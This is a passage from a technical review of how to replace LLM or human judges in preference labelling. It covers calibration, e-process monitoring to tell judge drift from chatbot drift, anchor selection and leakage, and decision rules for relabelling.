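The remaining error matters when a cut-off decides the outcome. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. Calibration on 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%.

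Calibration did much better at keeping average scores consistent. Rescoring the same essays with Sonnet 4.6 instead of 4.5 would make students appear 133 points worse. Calibrating each version separately on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, and a single calibration was typically off by less than seven points.

The test for a change of version compared the average scores that the old and new models gave the same anchor essays. With 20 essays, it detected each of four changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point change between the Opus versions, took about 100 essays to detect. If score changes vary between essays with a standard deviation of 47 points, the smallest in the study, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points. A 19-point change is then less than two standard errors, but with 100 essays it is about four.

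These remedies are less well supported than the finding that severity changes. The author tested them after registering the main hypotheses, mostly on data already collected. A correction may also fail under another rubric. When judges gave one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity changed by up to 0.8 standard deviations on the same essays.

The larger problem for preference labelling is that the judges scored texts one at a time instead of comparing them. A judge's severity cancels out when it compares two responses, but its disagreements with people about particular texts could reverse a preference. Calibration does not remove those disagreements, although some of the 159 points must be error in the human scores.

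### New judges on pairs of responses

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judge replacements mainly on pairs, comparing four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on three human-labelled sets. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one set and clearly raised it on another. No other step made a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between successive MiniMax releases.

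A new judge can change verdicts without changing accuracy, as can a reworded prompt. Suppose the old and new judges are each right on 800 of 1,000 pairs. If the new one corrects 60 of the old mistakes and makes 60 new ones, accuracy stays at 80% while 12% of the labels change. If the corrections mostly favour direct answers and the new mistakes favour cautious ones, the standard may have shifted by topic. A developer should therefore check the direction of the changes as well as the accuracy.

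Yang and colleagues also report a recording fault in their own experiment, in which judges debated each other. The software entered "A" whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict, and it kept no record of doing so, so they could not tell how much of the later change in verdicts came from the debate. The same fault could spoil a handover, because a new judge whose answer format the software could not read would seem to strongly prefer response A. They recommend storing the raw output, whether the software could read it, what the software recorded if not, and how it treated ties.

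### Telling a changed judge from changed responses

In live use, the responses may change at the same time as the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a developer whose LLM judge scores a chatbot's replies all day. If the average score falls, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Llama 2's near-ties were ambiguous in the same way.

Li's solution starts with an anchor set of items that people have scored. The original judge scores all of them before monitoring begins. The current judge then rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth ordinary item. The chatbot can't affect the anchors, so their scores should change only if the judge changes.

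For an anchor with human score $h$ and judge score $y$, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

The gap is 0.5 when the two scores match and lower when the judge is stricter. Let the baseline $g_0$ be the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. A judge that was always a little stricter than people has a baseline below 0.5 and causes no alarm as long as its average gap stays at that level.

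An e-process is a running score of the evidence that something has changed. It works like a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair as long as the judge stays the same. It starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by a factor. To test whether the judge has become stricter, the factor is

$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the software may choose only from earlier anchors. In this invented example, $g_0$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ stays at 1.

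| Anchor | Human score | Judge's score | Gap $g$ | Factor $e$ | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.23 |

The judge was stricter than people on two anchors and more lenient on one, so the evidence grew slightly. If this pattern repeated, the evidence would pass 100 at the 89th anchor.

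If the judge hasn't changed, the factors average 1 and the evidence score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, no matter how often the developer checks. Li ran ten of these scores at once, testing for greater strictness and greater leniency on each of five qualities, so raising an alarm when any score reaches 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

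A second e-process monitors the chatbot's ordinary scores for a fall in quality. The rule attributes a change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first, alone, or within a set number of items after the chatbot alarm, called the guard window. If the chatbot alarm comes first and the window ends without an anchor alarm, the rule attributes the change to the chatbot. With a window of 300 items, a chatbot alarm at item 700 and an anchor alarm at item 900 would be attributed to the judge. If the anchor alarm came at item 1,100, the rule would already have attributed the change to the chatbot.

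When both the judge and the chatbot have changed, the rule is meant to report only the change in the judge. This is reasonable because the chatbot's scores mean little until the developer has recalibrated the judge.

### How well the rule assigned blame

Li tested one real version change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and one prompt change, which told the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt. Each run used a fresh random stream of 1,200 items, either chatbot replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset or summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project. The counts below therefore refer to repeated runs of the same two changes.

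With 200 anchors and one rescored after every fifth item, the rule detected the version change in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot replies and 50 of 60 on summaries. Two of the 60 alarms on chatbot replies probably came before the change, since another comparison in the paper gives a genuine detection rate of 97%. Detection on the chatbot replies took a median of 498 items, or about 100 anchor scores. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20th item, the rule detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

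The version change was an easy test of whether the chatbot would be wrongly blamed for a change in the judge, because the new judge was more lenient and the chatbot monitor looked only for falling scores. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it could make an unchanged chatbot look worse. In half of the 120 runs, the chatbot had also become worse.

| Guard window | Judge correctly blamed, chatbot replies | Judge correctly blamed, summaries |
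|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The only drawback of a longer window is the extra time it takes. Using too few anchors is riskier, because the rule can miss a change or attribute it to the wrong source. In a test with an artificially strict judge, 50 anchors and infrequent rescoring, the rule attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

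Li says the usual alternative is to run a significance test on the most recent anchor scores each time a new score arrives. When nothing had changed, this test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on chatbot replies and 67% on summaries, compared with 3% for the e-process. The 5% risk of error applies to each look at the data, so even 20 independent looks would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A better-designed classical method kept false alarms to 8% on the chatbot replies but detected the version change in only 8% of runs.

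Li pools the anchors from all topics, which weakens the method when a judge changes on only one topic. If a tenth of the anchors are medical and the new judge is stricter only about medicine, the other nine tenths will show no change. A developer who cares particularly about dosing advice could run a separate e-process on medical anchors, but each process would then need a higher alarm threshold.

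### When calibration is the wrong remedy

Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that different upgrades need different remedies. Successive versions of three open-weight models scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments still varied between proposals.

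The recommendation is to calibrate a judge that has only changed in overall severity, rescore the old items if the new judge ranks them differently, and withhold a judge that no longer tells items apart. Calibration helps little in the last two cases. Even for Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line correction removed less than 8% of the variation across proposals in how scores changed.

The limitation is even stricter for preference labels. Suppose a judge scores the direct lisinopril answer 7 and the cautious one 6, and the developer converts these scores to an older judge's scale. Any conversion that keeps higher scores higher will leave the direct answer ahead, though it can change the size of the preference.

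Their test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also shows that anchors can understate a change. On 48 anchors, the newer model was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, and the two models' scores fell on opposite sides of a cut-off for 12.5% of items. On 220 ordinary proposals, the difference was 0.73 standard deviations, and the models disagreed on 33% of them. Calibration reduced the disagreement to 19%. Zhang and Yang count this pair as a success for their rule, which had recommended calibration. But the two models' rankings of the anchors were less alike (rank correlation 0.85) than repeated rankings by either model (0.89 and 0.92), and under the rule's ranking test, that is a reason to rescore.

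A new judge may also disagree with the old one because it is better. Gemma 4 ranked many items differently from its predecessor, Gemma 3, but it matched human reviewers most closely of the six open-weight judges, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29–0.35 for the others. Requiring Gemma 4 to agree with Gemma 3 would have lost that improvement.

### The overlap period

None of these studies tested a complete handover on preference labels. The procedure below combines their results with the evidence on exams, repeat labelling and guidelines. Its decision rules in particular have not been tested on preference pairs.

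The old and new judges, or the outgoing and incoming panels, should first label the same pairs, including the anchor set and a random sample of current work. The random sample is needed because Zhang and Yang's anchors understated the change in GPT. The guideline, and the prompt for an LLM judge, should stay the same until the comparison is complete. If a new judge needs a new prompt, the developer should also run the old judge with that prompt to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the judge.

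For LLM judges, the overlap may take only a few hours, but the old judge must still be available. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. It is therefore safer to store a baseline of each judge's verdicts on the anchors when it enters service, including several reruns with the responses in both orders.

A human panel needs a longer overlap. The classroom observers described earlier changed most in their first days of scoring, so an overlap confined to the first week could pick up differences caused by inexperience that will soon fade. New raters should finish their practice items before the comparison begins, and it should continue for at least two or three weeks. At least two raters from each panel should label each shared pair, so that the developer can compare disagreement between the panels with disagreement within them.

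Suppose the old and new judges label 400 pairs, each with one direct and one cautious answer, and they differ on 60. If 40 of the changes favour the cautious answer and 20 favour the direct one, the cautious answer's win rate has risen by five points, with a 95% interval of about one to nine points. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the changes would split 10 to 5, which could easily be chance. Four hundred pairs for each important kind of conflict is therefore a sensible target. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors are usually enough to diagnose a healthy judge, but that finding applies to numerical scores, which carry more information than a choice between two responses.

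### Choosing anchor pairs

Anchors should cover the topics and conflicts that occur in ordinary work, and the developer should know how hard each pair is. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) explains why, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two responses' scores determines how often each wins. With a gap of 0.2, the higher-scoring response wins 55% of the time, so a reversed verdict is unsurprising. With a gap of 3, it wins 95% of the time, so a reversal suggests that the judge has made a mistake or changed its standard.

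Close pairs are still useful in large numbers. One reversal on a pair that raters split 55 to 45 is almost no evidence of a change, but if most of the reversals on 400 such pairs are towards the more cautious response, the balance between helpfulness and caution has probably shifted. An anchor set therefore needs many close pairs to detect a change in priorities, as well as some clear pairs to catch serious errors.

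Some developers instead compare every new model with one fixed reference model, much as the summarisation project compared a baseline with human summaries. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested 22 reference models and found that the strongest and weakest were poor choices, because they win or lose nearly every comparison. A change is easier to detect with a reference of middling quality.

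### Leaked and outdated anchors

An anchor stops working if the new judge has seen it with its answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) prompted four models with a few questions from public tests and let them continue writing. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval, with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in a science test, with their answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash Base reproduced 9% of the programming problems and none of the science questions. Private anchor pairs should be much safer than these public benchmarks, but a developer may accidentally include its own anchors in the next judge's training set.

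A leaked anchor makes the new judge look more consistent with the old one than it is, because the new judge repeats the stored verdict from memory while applying a different standard to everything else. To check for this, the developer can write fresh pairs of similar difficulty and have experts label them. If the old judge matches the experts on 85% of both sets, but the new one matches them on 95% of the old anchors and 80% of the fresh pairs, the new judge has probably seen the old anchors. Human raters can also leak anchors by discussing them in a chat room, so incoming panels should label some fresh pairs too.

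Anchors also go out of date. If doctors change their advice on missed doses, a judge that follows the new advice will disagree with the stored label and appear to have drifted. Each anchor should therefore record the date and guideline version of its label, and an expert should review any anchor whose label several good judges reject.

Old anchor responses can become a poor test even when their labels are still right, because a judge that agrees with those labels could still misjudge newer responses. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on one generation of responses had difficulty with responses from newer models but coped fairly well with older ones.

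A reasonable refresh would replace about a quarter of the anchors at each handover with pairs from the current model. Experts and the outgoing judge should label the new anchors before the old ones are removed. If only the incoming judge labelled them, its own standard would become the reference, and later checks could not detect that the standard had changed. Keeping a permanent core of original anchors limits the error that builds up when each panel is linked only to the one before it. No study covered here has tested a refresh schedule.

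### Correct, relabel or reject

Experts should review a random sample of the pairs on which the old and new judges differ, without knowing which judge gave which verdict, because counting the changed verdicts doesn't show which judge is right. If the experts side with the new judge on 40 of 60 pairs, the 95% interval for the new judge's share is about 54% to 77%, which favours the new judge but not overwhelmingly.

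| Result of the overlap | New LLM judge | New human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Differences are no larger than on reruns or within a panel | Switch and keep the old labels | Switch and keep the old labels |
| One topic has changed, and experts prefer the old verdicts | Revise the prompt and test it on unused pairs | Recalibrate on that topic and test on unused pairs |
| Many verdicts have changed, and experts prefer the new ones | Switch and relabel the old data | Switch and relabel or drop the affected data |
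| Many verdicts have changed, and experts prefer the old ones | Reject the new judge | Retrain the panel before it labels training data |
| Nearly all verdicts are ties, or follow the order of the responses | Check the prompt and software, then reject | Check the instructions and each rater's attention |

Relabelling is much more practical with an LLM judge, which can relabel a million old pairs. This gives the training data a single standard without statistical correction. A developer with a human panel will usually have to limit relabelling to the topics that changed. A reworded prompt is worth trying before rejecting an LLM judge, because a paraphrase restored some of the variation in Mistral's scores.

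A developer can still correct a win rate when it can't correct single labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate a judge's error rates on human-labelled items and use them to adjust its overall result. They tested the method on pairwise comparisons from Chatbot Arena as well as in simulations. Suppose experts' labels show that a new judge recognises 90% of the pairs the direct answer should win ($q_1$) and 70% of those the cautious answer should win ($q_0$). If the judge gives the direct answer a win rate $p$ of 50%, the corrected rate is

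$$\frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.5 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} \approx 33\%$$

With 100 expert-labelled pairs of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 44%, however many other pairs the judge labels. The correction is useful for comparing two chatbots or tracking a trend. It doesn't identify which of the judge's labels are wrong, so a reward model trained on them would still learn the judge's mistakes.

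### Monitoring after the switch

Once the new judge or panel is in use, occasional anchors can show whether it stays consistent. Li's method needs numerical scores, but the same mathematics works for choices. Suppose the judge chose the cautious answer on 40% of a set of anchor pairs during the handover, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 60%. The developer starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplying it by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4) each time the judge picks a cautious answer and by two-thirds (0.4 divided by 0.6) each time it picks a direct one. While the rate stays at 40%, the average factor is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 1, so the score does not grow on average.

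A second score tests for a change towards directness. Raising an alarm when either score reaches 20 limits the total risk of a false alarm to 10%. If the rate rises to 60%, detecting the change takes about 40 anchors on average. Detecting a rise to 50% takes about 150, using factors chosen for that smaller change. With one anchor for every 20 ordinary pairs, the developer would detect the larger change after about 800 ordinary pairs and the smaller one after about 3,000.

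This pairwise version is untested, and it needs extra care with human raters. Several anchors in a row might go to one cautious rater, and evidence of a change would grow even though the panel hadn't changed. Assigning anchors to raters at random reduces that risk, and no rater should see the same anchor twice within a few weeks.
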